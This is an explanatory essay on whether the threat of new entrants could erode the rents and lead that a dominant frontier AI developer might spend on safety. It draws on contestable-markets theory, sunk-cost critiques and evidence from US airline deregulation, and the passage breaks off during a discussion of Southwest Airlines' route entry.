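# Can the threat of new entrants discipline a dominant AI developer?

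## Why a dominant developer might fund more safety, and why entry matters

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Training these models is so expensive that some economists expect only a handful of firms to continue, and perhaps eventually just one. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such concentration would be good. One argument for a dominant developer is that it would earn more than it needs to stay in business and could spend the extra money on safety research. With no close rival about to overtake it, it could also use its lead to test a model for longer or hold it back.

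The argument assumes that the money and the head start would last. Economists distinguish actual competition, between firms already selling in a market, from potential competition, the pressure from firms that could start selling there. A developer with no actual competitors might still worry about a smaller laboratory a few months behind it, or about its own senior researchers, who could leave and raise money for their own company. If such entrants could arrive fast enough, the incumbent (the firm already serving the market) might have to set its prices and rush its work as if they were already competing with it. Its dominance would then bring little extra safety, however large its market share.

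### What a frontier model costs

A developer first trains a model by using computers to process a very large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Businesses often buy inference through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers, and they pay by the amount of text processed. Some developers instead publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, so that anyone can download and run them.

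A newcomer can also build on a model whose weights are secret through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes an early case, Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by further training a small Meta model on outputs from ChatGPT. Later tests found that imitations of this kind did well on general requests but lacked the breadth and depth of the leading models. That evidence dates from 2023, and newer measurements are needed to show how closely followers can now match a leader.

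Training is a fixed cost, meaning that it does not depend on how much the firm sells. Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024) calls high fixed training costs the main barrier to entry. A sunk cost is the part of an outlay that a firm cannot get back when it leaves the market. A company that buys chips, trains a model and then gives up can sell the chips, but it cannot recover what it spent on salaries and electricity. An entrant with high fixed costs needs many customers, and the more of those costs are sunk, the more it loses if the customers do not come.

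Vipra and Korinek argue that the market tends toward concentration because training a model has a high fixed cost. If training costs *F*, each unit of use costs *c* and the firm sells *q* units, the average cost of a unit is *F/q + c*, which falls as sales grow. They cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. That is about $100 per customer with one million customers, or $1 with 100 million. The estimate is old, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure. The firm with the most customers can undercut everyone else, and a second firm that trains an equivalent model duplicates a cost that society has already paid. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could.

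Vipra and Korinek describe other forces that also push toward concentration. One general model can serve many industries with small adjustments, and the people and computing power needed for the very best models are scarce. Both are easier to find for models behind the frontier, so they expected intense competition there and a concentrated market at the top. They thought the market might still be large enough to support several firms despite the duplicated cost.

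### Rents, slack and a lead

Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what a firm needs to keep its capital and staff in the business. A monopolist earns it by selling less, at a higher price, than competing firms would. Rent gives a firm slack, meaning money, staff or time that it can spend on aims other than profit without endangering itself. Slack doesn't guarantee such spending, because the owners can pay the money out to themselves or put it into a bigger model.

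A lead is the time a follower would need to match what the leader can already do. A developer nine months ahead can add six months of testing and still release first. Rents and leads often go together, but a company that sells below cost to win customers may have a long lead and no rents. A company whose model is built into widely used office software may earn rents even if the model is second best. Entry could therefore remove a developer's rents without ending its lead, or the reverse.

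Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, credits Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, with inventions that led to the semiconductor, the laser and the solar cell. He attributes this success at least partly to AT&T's long-distance monopoly, and suggests that without those profits the company might have pushed the laboratory towards work with a quicker commercial payoff. He also notes that competition tends to reduce profit margins and leave firms less free capital for risky projects.

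AT&T also invented the answering machine, the fibre-optic cable and the speakerphone, but kept them off the market for fear of what they would do to its business. The public learned of this after an antitrust settlement in 1956 forced the company to license its patents. A dominant AI developer could likewise pay for excellent safety research and then decline to act on a finding that threatened its sales. Corrigan thinks AT&T would have had more reason to sell these products if it had faced potential entry. Bell Labs is therefore an example of what a company did with rents that nobody was threatening, and it provides no evidence that rents survive a threat.

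### Who has argued for fewer developers

Before the present industry took shape, OpenAI worried in its 2018 Charter that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. Keeping this promise would have removed OpenAI, a strong competitor, from the race but could not have stopped new developers from joining.

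OpenAI's later statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), has no such clause. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) takes the omission to mean that the company will no longer step aside, but Altman does not retract the promise. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also writes that power over superintelligence should lie with people "in a decentralized way" and not with a small handful of companies. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, decentralisation here means wide access for users. One central provider could offer that, so Altman should not be read as advocating many competing developers.

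The fullest treatment of the single-developer idea is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that considers merging all Western AGI development into one project. A merged project would have no Western rival to race. Combining everyone's computing power might also speed up its early progress and lengthen its lead over China. It could then use that lead to slow down or pause between human-level and superintelligent AI, the period in which Forethought thinks safety work is most valuable.

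Forethought nevertheless opposes the merger, though with much hesitation. China might speed up in response, which would cancel the gain. Regulation could reduce racing among several Western projects, and competition can itself help safety, because rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers want them and can recognise them. Forethought's deciding reason is the danger of putting so much power in one place, including the risk of a coup. That judgement depends on how large each risk is. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many in the field do, and someone with a much higher estimate could accept most of the analysis and still prefer one project.

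A merger of this kind would also protect a developer from new entrants in a way that merely outselling its rivals does not protect a private company. Forethought's single project would hold the West's pooled computing power and work closely with the US government, so a newcomer would have few resources left to build with.

If competitive pressure leads developers to skimp on safety research, as Vipra and Korinek think it may, they would prefer a monopoly in responsible hands to a breakneck race, since it gives society time to understand and regulate the technology. A few developers are also easier to monitor than many. But Vipra and Korinek see risks in monopoly too. A monopolist can spend its profits on capability as easily as on safety, and it may reach dangerous models sooner than several poorer firms would. It also has more to spend on lobbying against the rules meant to restrain it.

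Vipra and Korinek point out that a firm whose customers cannot easily leave has less reason to invest in quality, which they take to include safety. This is their main disagreement with the hopeful view of dominance, which holds that a firm without competitors has more room to be careful. They therefore want governments both to keep the market contestable and to hold the leading developers to safety standards, much as governments regulate public utilities. In economic theory, a market is contestable if firms can enter and leave it without losing money on the way out, so that even a single seller cannot keep high profits. Under that plan, safety would not have to depend on high profits, and it would matter less if new entrants competed them away.

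### What the threat of entry could take away

Forethought's note gives a rule of thumb that shows how the threat might work. Suppose training costs *C* and the market brings in revenue *R*, ignoring inference costs. If *R* is more than 2*C*, a second developer can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its training costs. A lone developer can therefore earn at most 2*C* in revenue without attracting an entrant, so its profit, *R − C*, is at most *C*, the cost of one training run.

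If the follower can train an equivalent model for half as much, perhaps because it distils the leader's outputs, entry becomes profitable as soon as *R* exceeds *C*. The leader breaks even at that same point, so its protected profit is zero.

This very crude calculation probably makes entry look too easy. Two sellers seldom share a market at the old price. If the entrant's arrival sets off price cuts, total revenue shrinks, and an entrant that foresees this will stay out of markets that look profitable at current prices. Customers may also prefer the firm they know. Both effects would let the incumbent keep a larger rent, and how much larger depends on what the entrant expects the incumbent to do.

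The lead is limited in a similar way, but in months instead of dollars. A developer can delay a release without losing its position only until someone else can catch up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives some idea of how a developer reasons when others are close. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to certain protections regardless of what its competitors did. The current version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

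Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so even here the company is responding to something it expects. But its rivals already exist, so the policy is evidence about actual competition, and a dominant firm that faced only possible entrants might feel much less pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says competition was not the only reason for the change. It says the old policy attached very burdensome measures to higher capability thresholds, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one.

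### The frontier in 2026

No company currently dominates the frontier. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the makers of the most capable models in 2023, and all three are still at the frontier in 2026. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with them on price as well as performance. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), a later version of the same study, describes "fierce competition among the leading players" but also economies of scale that may yet concentrate the market.

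The most recent count comes from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), with data to April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers on what it calls the AI economic frontier, which consists of the best model available at each price, rose from two to eight. Models typically stayed there for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A cheap model of modest ability can be on this frontier, so fewer than eight firms may be competing at the highest level of capability. The OECD does not expect competition to sustain itself, because chips, cloud computing and skilled staff are concentrated in a few firms, and it thinks the risks to competition will grow.

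A dominant developer is therefore a hypothetical case, which we can reason about using evidence from today's rivalry. The threat of entry depends on whether a new firm could get enough money, people and chips, and have a fair chance of recovering its outlay before the incumbent reacted. If it could, the incumbent might cut its prices, build more capacity or release its models sooner. A price cut would leave less money for safety research, and a faster release would leave less time for testing, so the effect on safety depends on which response the incumbent chose.

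## Contestable markets theory and the problem of sunk costs

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982) that a firm with no competitors may still have to sell at cost. Baumol (1982) summarised the theory in *Contestable Markets*, his farewell address as president of the American Economic Association. If the theory applied to frontier AI, a dominant developer would have no rents to put into safety. But the theory requires entry and exit to be free in a very strict sense, and much of the later argument is about what happens when they are only almost free.

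### Hit-and-run entry

In a perfectly contestable market, Baumol's strict version of the idea, free entry means that a newcomer can use the same technology at the same cost as the incumbent, and that customers think no worse of its product. Entry may still require enormous fixed costs, but none of them can be sunk, so a firm that leaves loses only ordinary wear and tear on its equipment.

The theory also works only if customers would switch to an entrant before the incumbent could change its price. Otherwise, it would not make sense for Baumol's entrants to decide whether to enter based on the incumbent's current price.

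A newcomer to such a market can use hit-and-run entry: it slightly undercuts the incumbent, takes its customers, profits until the incumbent changes its price, and then sells its equipment and leaves. Because the newcomer cannot lose money by trying this, somebody will try it whenever the incumbent earns more than a normal return, even briefly. The incumbent can prevent entry only by charging a price that leaves an entrant nothing to gain, which Baumol, Panzar and Willig call a sustainable price. For a lone seller with a fixed cost, the sustainable price equals its average cost, because it would lose money if it charged less and attract an entrant if it charged more.

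Baumol gets a stronger result for markets with two or more sellers, where the price must equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. An entrant can take all of one firm's customers and a few of another's, and so can profit from any gap between price and marginal cost. Economists already expected something like this of competitive markets, and Tye (1989) suggests that the theory's chief original contribution is its analysis of a single seller.

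Baumol argues that contestability rules out waste as well as profit. If the incumbent spends more than it needs to, an entrant with lower costs can undercut it. An entrant could therefore undercut a developer that spends money on safety research, unless customers paid extra for that research or regulators required every entrant to do the same.

Baumol also found a case in which no price protects an efficient incumbent. Suppose demand is growing and capacity costs less per unit when a firm builds more at once. The incumbent builds enough for today's customers and plans to add a smaller block later. It cannot recover the cost of the later block from its current customers, because an entrant serving only them would undercut it. So it must charge later buyers enough to cover the small block's high unit cost. An entrant that waits and then builds the full capacity at once can charge less. The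 entrant wins the market, even though society has paid for much of the capacity twice. When entry is free, a fast-growing market can therefore be harder to hold than a static one.

Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely, if ever, meet it. He guessed that markets close to the ideal would end up with roughly the efficient number of firms, but his critics showed that being close to the ideal may do nothing to restrain prices.

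### A worked example

Suppose that yearly demand is *Q* = 100 − *P*, where *P* is the price and *Q* the number of units sold. Each unit costs 10 to produce. A firm must also rent equipment for 900 a year, which it can hand back at any time without penalty. Its yearly profit is

(*P* − 10)(100 − *P*) − 900.

An incumbent that faces no threat of entry charges 55. It sells 45 units at a margin of 45 each, earning 2,025 before rent and 1,125 after.

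If entry and exit are free, the firm's profit falls to zero. It charges a price of about 21.5 and sells about 78.5 units. That price just covers the running cost of 10 a unit and the rent, which comes to about 11.5 a unit.

Now suppose that a newcomer must also spend 500 that it cannot recover, perhaps on advertising, and that the incumbent takes a year to change its price. The newcomer has only that year to earn back its 500, because it will make no profit once the incumbent responds. The incumbent is therefore safe from entry at any price that yields a profit of no more than 500 a year. The highest such price is 30, at which it sells 70 units with a margin of 20 each, for a total of 1,400, and keeps 500 after paying 900 in rent. Economists call this a limit price, the highest price that does not make entry worthwhile.

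Ignoring interest, entry pays only if

π(*P*) × *L* > *S*,

where π(*P*) is the yearly profit available at the incumbent's price, *L* is the response lag in years (the time the incumbent takes to answer) and *S* is the sunk cost. This is the entry condition. It implies that the incumbent can safely earn *S/L* a year, up to the full monopoly profit. With a sunk cost of 500, the result depends heavily on the lag:

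| Response lag | Highest safe price | Incumbent's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25.4 | 250 |
| 1 year | 30 | 500 |
| 6 months | 43.8 | 1,000 |
| Under about 5.3 months | 55 | 1,125 |

With the shortest lags, a newcomer could not earn back its 500 even at the monopoly price, so the incumbent can ignore the threat of entry.

A newcomer would pay the sunk cost only once, but the incumbent's protection lasts as long as every possible entrant faces the same calculation. With a lag of one year, a one-off cost of 500 lets the incumbent keep 500 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth 10,000 today, so a fairly modest barrier could in principle support a large and lasting safety budget.

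### When the incumbent can answer quickly

Baumol sets *S* to zero and leaves *L* positive. Several early critics asked why the incumbent should be so slow. Amavilah (2012) summarizes the first reactions to the theory in *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig’s Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure*, which he wrote for a graduate seminar in 1989. He names Martin Weitzman, and Schwartz and Reynolds writing together, as critics of Baumol's assumption. They objected in 1983 that the theory lets entrants adjust faster than incumbents. Amavilah compares this to a game whose rules give one player the first move. An entrant usually has to hire staff, obtain equipment and find customers, while the incumbent may only have to change its price list.

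A second difficulty is whether a firm can have large fixed costs but no sunk costs, as Nomoto (野本) asks in *コンテスタビリティ理論批判* ("A Critique of Contestability Theory"). The worked example gives some reason for doubt. If a firm could rent the equipment for a single day, at about 2.5, make a year's supply in that day and store it, the fixed cost would almost disappear, and so would the advantage of being large. Fixed costs matter only if something prevents this. The product may not keep, the equipment may be too slow, or the owner may insist on a minimum rental period. But a minimum rental period is itself a sunk cost for a firm that wants to leave early. Amavilah thinks the theory may be most useful for perishable goods. AI inference is perishable in the sense that a developer can't answer requests before they arrive, but a trained model is not.

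The most damaging criticism came from *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* (Stiglitz 1987), which kept a small sunk cost and removed the lag. In its model, two firms can make the same product at the same running cost. If both are in the market, each undercuts the other until the price falls to running cost (Bertrand competition). The second firm has to sink some amount, however small, to enter. It expects to earn nothing above its running costs and therefore to lose whatever it sank, so it stays out and the incumbent charges the full monopoly price.

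The size of the sunk cost hardly matters in this argument. It must be smaller than the monopoly profit, or the first firm would not have entered either, but one cent is enough to keep the second firm away. If the sunk cost is exactly zero, *L* is zero and so is the left-hand side of the entry condition at any price. The newcomer then has nothing to lose, and the outcome can be either competitive prices or the monopoly price.

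Stiglitz concludes that fiercer competition after entry weakens the threat of entry. His disagreement with Baumol is then largely about the ratio *S/L*. Of two industries with tiny sunk costs and quick responses, one may behave almost like Baumol's model and the other like Stiglitz's. In the discussion printed with Stiglitz's paper, Carl Shapiro made the related point that potential entrants influence today's price only if it is closely connected to the price they would face after entering.

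Stiglitz thought that incumbents usually respond quickly, because changing a price is easier than changing production and a firm can promise in its sales contracts to match any rival's offer. He also noted that airline fares typically fell soon after a new carrier arrived. Sam Peltzman, commenting on the paper, found this treatment of delays arbitrary. He thought delays arise because noticing a rival's move and judging its consequences takes time and money, so economists cannot assume them away.

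An AI developer's lag in responding to an entrant depends on the response required. The developer can cut its API price in a day, but it may need months to train a better model. If the entrant offers a similar model at a lower price, a quick price cut may be enough to defeat it. If the entrant's model is better, or suits some customers much better, a discount may not win customers back. Stiglitz finds that entry is easier when products are imperfect substitutes, because competition after entry is less fierce.

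Milder competition also changes the numbers. Suppose the rent in the worked example were 700 instead of 900. Suppose also that each firm chose how much to sell, taking the other's sales as given, instead of undercutting without limit. The price would settle at 40. Each firm would sell 30 units and keep 200 a year, so the newcomer would recover its 500 in two and a half years. Entry would be profitable even against an incumbent that responded at once. But a price of 40 is far above the 18.6 that perfect contestability would produce at the lower rent. In such cases rivals enter, and the incumbent keeps some of its excess profit.

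Having more potential entrants does not always put more pressure on the incumbent. In several of Stiglitz's models, a newcomer stays out because it expects a second newcomer to do to it what it would do to the incumbent. A developer that could overtake the leader cheaply might hesitate for this reason if others could follow just as cheaply.

Stiglitz doubted that people reason as strictly as his models require. A potential entrant may judge the incumbent by its past behaviour or see some chance of a mild response. In the worked example, suppose the entrant thinks that the incumbent will either respond at once or leave its price at 55 for a year. A sunk cost of 1 keeps the entrant out only if it puts the chance of the slow response below 0.1%. A sunk cost of 500 keeps it out if that chance is below 44%. Tiny sunk costs therefore deter only entrants who are almost certain of an immediate response,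 while large ones can also deter entrants who are much less sure. Stiglitz accepts that markets with small sunk costs may look much like markets with none.

The evidence also suggests that the effect of sunk costs depends on their size. In *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs*, Coursey, Isaac and colleagues (1984) ran laboratory markets with sunk costs that were neither zero nor prohibitive. These costs weakened support for the strong version of contestability, and the markets followed a wide variety of patterns over time. Kessides and Tang, in *Sunk Costs, Market Contestability, and the Size Distribution of Firms*, find support for the prediction that firm sizes vary less in industries with low sunk costs. This finding is more relevant to how efficiently an industry is organised than to the profits of a lone seller.

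Peltzman looked for signs that incumbents in concentrated industries keep newcomers out. In a sample of American industries between 1972 and 1982, the number of firms grew by about 5% on average where the four largest firms had more than 60% of sales, and by about 2% where the four largest had less than 20%. He called the test crude, and the results varied enormously within each group. Still, they count against the idea that incumbents deter entry so often that few firms enter concentrated industries.

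### Research as a sunk cost

Stiglitz argued that contestability theory fits industries that depend on research and development especially badly, because they combine large sunk costs with an advantage of size. Spending on researchers' time is sunk, and a discovery is worth more to a larger firm. For example, a discovery that saves a dollar a unit is worth $1,000 a year to a firm making 1,000 units a year and $10,000 to a firm making 10,000. Training a frontier model also involves large sunk costs and gives larger firms an advantage.

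One of his models shows how little an incumbent might have to do to protect a research lead. Two firms can compete for a patent that goes to whoever first completes a fixed number of experiments. The incumbent moves first, running a small batch of experiments earlier than it otherwise would and announcing that it will match any batch its rival runs. The rival sees that it can never get ahead, so it does no research. The incumbent then proceeds at the same leisurely pace as a monopolist without rivals. This would be close to ideal for a safety-minded developer, since it would keep its rents without having to rush.

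The result depends on research being predictable and visible. Daniel McFadden, in another comment on Stiglitz's paper, points out that a small head start does not guarantee victory when experiments can fail or succeed by chance. A rival may think the race is worth entering, and the incumbent needs a larger lead to discourage it. AI research is uncertain, and developers keep much of it secret, so a dominant developer would find it hard to keep a promise to match every rival's experiment.

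The incumbent does worse in another of Stiglitz's models, in which it buys a plant for 4,050 instead of renting its equipment. The plant lasts three years and has no resale value. At a price of 55, the incumbent earns 2,025 a year before paying for the plant. With no threat of entry, it would replace the plant every three years and keep an average of 675 a year. But a newcomer could build a plant shortly before the incumbent's wore out, endure a brief price war and then have the market to itself. The incumbent prevents this by replacing its plant early. If interest rates are close to zero, it has to do so about every two years, which uses up all of its profit even though customers still pay 55.

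At higher interest rates the incumbent keeps some profit, but the threat of entry still costs it money without benefiting anyone else. The OECD found that models typically stay on its AI economic frontier for only a few months, which suggests that a trained model may have a short commercial life too. A dominant developer might keep entrants away by training each successor earlier than it needed to, and its rents could then disappear without any fall in price.

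### Contracts signed before entry

*Sunk Costs, Contestability, and the Latent Contract Market* (Stefanadis, 1999) recounts how Baumol, Panzar and Willig replied to their critics in 1983. They argued that a newcomer can avoid a price war by signing up customers before it spends anything. If the contracts last as long as the investment, the incumbent's price cut comes too late to matter. The incumbent must offer equally good terms in advance, so it ends up pricing at average cost despite the sunk cost.

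Suppose the 500 in the worked example pays for something that lasts five years. Ignoring interest again, a newcomer with five-year contracts needs to recover only 100 a year and can offer a price of about 23. With one-year contracts, it must recover the whole 500 in a year and cannot charge less than 30. This is the same price as when the incumbent takes a year to respond, because a one-year contract and a one-year delay both protect the newcomer for a year. Shorter contracts therefore let the incumbent charge a higher price.

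Schwartz and Reynolds doubted that such contracts were generally available. According to Stefanadis, they objected that newcomers often cannot sign customers before entering a market, and that many monopolised industries with sunk costs use short-term contracts.

Stefanadis answers that the contracts may hold prices down even if nobody signs them. In his model, a supplier must renew its sunk investment every period, and contracts last one period. Suppose there are 100 customers who each want one unit per period and would pay up to 55 for it. The investment costs 900, each unit costs 10 to produce, and each contract costs 3 to arrange, while ordinary sales cost nothing to arrange. If customers use contracts, competition brings the price to 22, which covers 9 for the investment, 10 for production and 3 for the contract.

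Now let the incumbent sell without contracts at the same price of 22. Customers are no worse off, and the incumbent saves 3 on each of them, or 300 per period. It could raise its price to 55 and make 3,600, but only once, since customers would insist on contracts from then on and its profit would fall to zero. Restraint pays if

300 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3,600,

where δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. This holds if the interest rate is no more than about 9% per period. A less patient incumbent would not keep its side of the bargain, but customers could still use contracts and pay 22. The discipline fails if arranging a contract costs more than 36. Contracts are then too expensive to be a credible alternative, and the incumbent charges 55.

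This is only one of many possible outcomes in Stefanadis's model, and it depends on customers and the incumbent trusting each other to continue the arrangement. He also assumes that customers decide one after another whether to sign with a newcomer. If they all decided at once, each might refuse because it expected the others to refuse, leaving the newcomer with too few customers to cover its costs. That could be a serious problem for a new AI developer with many small potential customers.

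Large customers are better placed to create competition for themselves. Stefanadis describes American freight customers who had access to only one railway and began building their own track to reach a competitor's line. Houston Lighting & Power spent $24 million on ten miles of track. Railway companies at first dismissed such plans, then started offering better rates and service to stop them. Small customers could not make the same threat and did less well. However, the competing railway already existed in this case, so customers only had to build a connection to it.

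Long contracts can also protect the incumbent. Stiglitz gives an example in which customers sign lifetime contracts when they enter the market, because signing repeatedly would cost them more. At any moment only the newest customers are available, one seller signs them all, and everyone pays the monopoly price even though the industry has many firms. Peltzman thought the example was contrived. He expected that if buyers and a potential seller could all gain from breaking the monopoly, someone would find a way to do it, perhaps a group of buyers who would underwrite the newcomer's sunk costs.

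Stiglitz adds that it may be virtually impossible to write a contract for the results of research, because nobody can fully specify the product, the delivery date and the price in advance. A laboratory trying to overtake the leader would face this problem because it would be selling a model it had not yet trained. A follower could write a contract more easily, because it could promise to match the leader's current model on agreed tests at a lower price, and a large customer could check whether it had done so.

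## US airline deregulation as a test of the theory

The American airline industry became the main test case for contestability. From 1938 a federal regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 began to remove these controls. Many routes had too few passengers for more than one or two airlines, so deregulation risked replacing regulated monopolies with unregulated ones. Contestability theory offered some reassurance. Aircraft are expensive, but an airline that abandons a route can fly them elsewhere or sell them, so very little of the cost of entering a route seemed to be sunk.

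### The first evidence from fares

In *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation* (1981), Bailey and Panzar argued that the threat of entry was already holding down fares on many routes. Bailey was a member of the Civil Aeronautics Board at the time, and Panzar had helped develop the theory.

They accepted that many routes were natural monopolies. Large aircraft cost less per passenger than small ones. On a 1,500-mile flight with three-quarters of the seats full, each passenger cost about $81 in a Boeing 727 and $69 in the much larger DC-10. One airline with a few large aircraft could therefore serve a quiet route more cheaply than two airlines with smaller ones. In January 1980, over a year after deregulation, a single airline served 1,161 of the 1,686 nonstop routes they counted. But airlines often moved between routes, starting 449 nonstop services and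 dropping 332 in the year to July 1979.

Bailey and Panzar tested whether this mobility restrained fares by using a difference in the remaining fare caps. The CAB still capped fares using a formula based on distance. The large national airlines could generally charge about 5% more than the formula, while smaller regional airlines could often charge 30% more or slightly above that. A regional airline that was alone on a route could therefore charge well above the national airlines' cap unless something other than regulation stopped it.

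Regional monopolists charged more than that ceiling 75% of the time on routes of 201 to 400 miles, but 85% of them kept their fares close to it on routes of over 600 miles. The national airlines had a huge fleet of aircraft suited to longer routes but few suited to short ones. Bailey and Panzar concluded that the regional airlines held down fares on their longer routes because they feared entry.

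This fear did not push fares below the national airlines' ceiling. Aircraft were scarce in 1979, and a national airline could earn roughly the ceiling fare on its existing routes, so it had no reason to move an aircraft for less. The threat of entry thus limited the incumbent's price to what the entrant could earn elsewhere, which may be well above cost when entrants have other good opportunities.

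Daniel Kaplan, a CAB economist, compared fares on 43 routes served by regional airlines. On routes of up to 400 miles, fares relative to the formula were about 16 percentage points lower where a national airline also flew. On longer routes the difference was about one point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Contestability theory predicts the result on the longer routes, because if the threat of entry already holds fares down, a competitor's arrival should make no difference.

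This evidence is suggestive but thin. The formula underestimated the cost of short flights, so some of the high fares on short routes reflected costs rather than market power. Bailey and Panzar also claimed near-perfect contestability only for the regional airlines' medium and long routes in late 1979 and early 1980. They did not extend the claim to the national airlines' routes, because few newcomers had enough aircraft to threaten those airlines. When the small carrier Air Florida began flying between the Northeast and Florida, for example, the national airlines did not bother to match its fares.

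The monopolists that seemed to be under control were therefore small companies surrounded by much larger ones. A dominant AI developer would be in a similar position only if potential entrants had far more resources than it, and otherwise it would be more like a national airline.

### The number of actual competitors mattered

Later studies were much less favourable to the theory. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) reviews three decades of research on deregulation. Several studies, including Borenstein (1989) and Hurdle and colleagues (1989), found that fares depended significantly on how many airlines actually served a route. Fares were markedly higher on routes with one airline and tended to fall when a second and then a third arrived.

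In a perfectly contestable market, fares would have been at cost before a second airline entered a route. Borenstein and Rose conclude that potential competition generally had only a modest effect, and that by the end of the 1980s economists seldom applied contestability theory to airlines.

By then the idea had influenced policy. Airline mergers peaked in the mid-1980s, when competition authorities were relatively lenient and gave more weight to the view that potential competitors, like actual ones, could restrain prices. Concentration on the average route fell after deregulation but began to rise again in the late 1980s.

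### What an entrant could not recover

Aircraft turned out to be a less secure investment than the theory suggested. They have an active resale market, but their value drops for every airline at once when demand for air travel falls. An airline that loses to a competitor on one route can still move its aircraft elsewhere at little cost. But if it wants to leave the industry because many people have stopped flying, as happened after the attacks of September 2001, it has to sell when prices are low. Borenstein and Rose add that airlines in financial trouble may get even less in a forced sale.

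An entrant also needs access to airports. Incumbents often held gates on long leases and could decide whether to sublet them, and a few congested airports rationed take-off and landing slots. Bailey and Panzar, who noticed this problem early, describe how Laker Airways could not get space at New York's Kennedy Airport, even though at least one airline's terminal had room. Laker had to sell its tickets elsewhere in the city and bus its passengers to the airport.

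Their figures on new services support this. The airline already served both airports in 270 of the 449 cases, and it served neither in only nine. Adding a route was easy for an airline that already had staff and facilities at each end.

Deregulation also led airlines to reorganise their routes around hubs, large airports where passengers change planes. An airline can offer frequent flights from its hub because connecting passengers help to fill them. A newcomer that serves only one route from the same airport has no connecting passengers, so it cannot offer as many flights without leaving seats empty. It would need to build much of a rival network to compete on equal terms.

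American Airlines launched a frequent-flyer programme in the early 1980s, and other airlines soon copied it. These programmes give disproportionately large rewards to people who fly often with one airline, so a traveller who tries a newcomer gives up more than the miles from that trip. Airlines offered similar rewards to travel agents, who sold most tickets at the time. A newcomer had to overcome this loyalty and make itself known, and it could not recover its advertising spending if it left.

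Many new airlines still entered, and Borenstein and Rose count 47 that had joined the industry by 1984. Of the airlines that began interstate service by then, only seven were still operating in 1990, and only two when Borenstein and Rose wrote. Most of these companies were bought or went into liquidation, whereas hit-and-run entrants would have left quickly with a profit. Borenstein and Rose find the failure rate puzzling because many of the newcomers had much lower costs than the established airlines.

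### Higher fares at hubs

If these obstacles protected incumbents, fares should have been higher where one airline dominated an airport. The Transportation Research Board's *Airline Competition at Hub Airports and Complaints of Unfair Conduct* (1999) examined the 1,000 busiest American airport pairs, adjusting for distance and the cities' population and income. Of the 75 most expensive routes, 54 began or ended at one of 12 concentrated hubs.

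The airlines replied that hubs are in business centres, where travellers want frequent flights at convenient times, which cost more to provide. Many other airports, they said, serve holidaymakers looking for cheap tickets. Borenstein and Rose think the cost difference is too small to explain the gap in fares. They also point out that charging more to customers who care less about price is itself a use of market power, so a large share of business travellers does not rule out market power.

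Changes in fares over time help separate the two explanations. Between 1990 and 1998, average fares fell by about 20% after inflation in Dayton, Nashville and Raleigh-Durham, three cities where the main airline had closed its hub. Fares fell by 33% in Atlanta and 40% in Salt Lake City, where low-fare airlines had arrived. In Charlotte and Pittsburgh, where no low-fare airline had established itself, fares fell by less than 5%. The Transportation Research Board considers the fall in the former hubs hard to reconcile with the idea that business travel explains high fares.

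These comparisons cover a few cities, and other things may have changed as well. But low-fare airlines could in principle have entered Charlotte and Pittsburgh throughout the period, and that possibility evidently helped passengers much less than the airlines' actual arrival did in Atlanta and Salt Lake City.

In return for high fares, passengers at hubs got far more direct flights than their cities could otherwise have supported. Hub dominance may have weakened later. Borenstein and Rose find that fare differences between airports narrowed considerably from 1996 to 2011, as Southwest and other low-cost airlines expanded.

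### When Southwest was about to arrive

Most of these studies could not identify exactly when an incumbent had reason to expect a new competitor. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2005) used the expansion of Southwest Airlines, the largest and most successful low-cost carrier, to date the threat.

In October 2006, for example, Southwest began flying from Washington Dulles. It already served Cleveland but did not immediately fly between the two. With staff and gates at both airports, however, it could easily add the route. In the study, a route counts as threatened once Southwest serves both ends but does not yet fly between them.

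Southwest's presence at both of a route's airports is a good predictor of entry. The chance that it would start flying the route in the next quarter was about 0.25% when it served only one of the airports and 18.5% when it served both. If the 18.5% rate stayed constant, Southwest would enter more than half of its threatened routes within a year.

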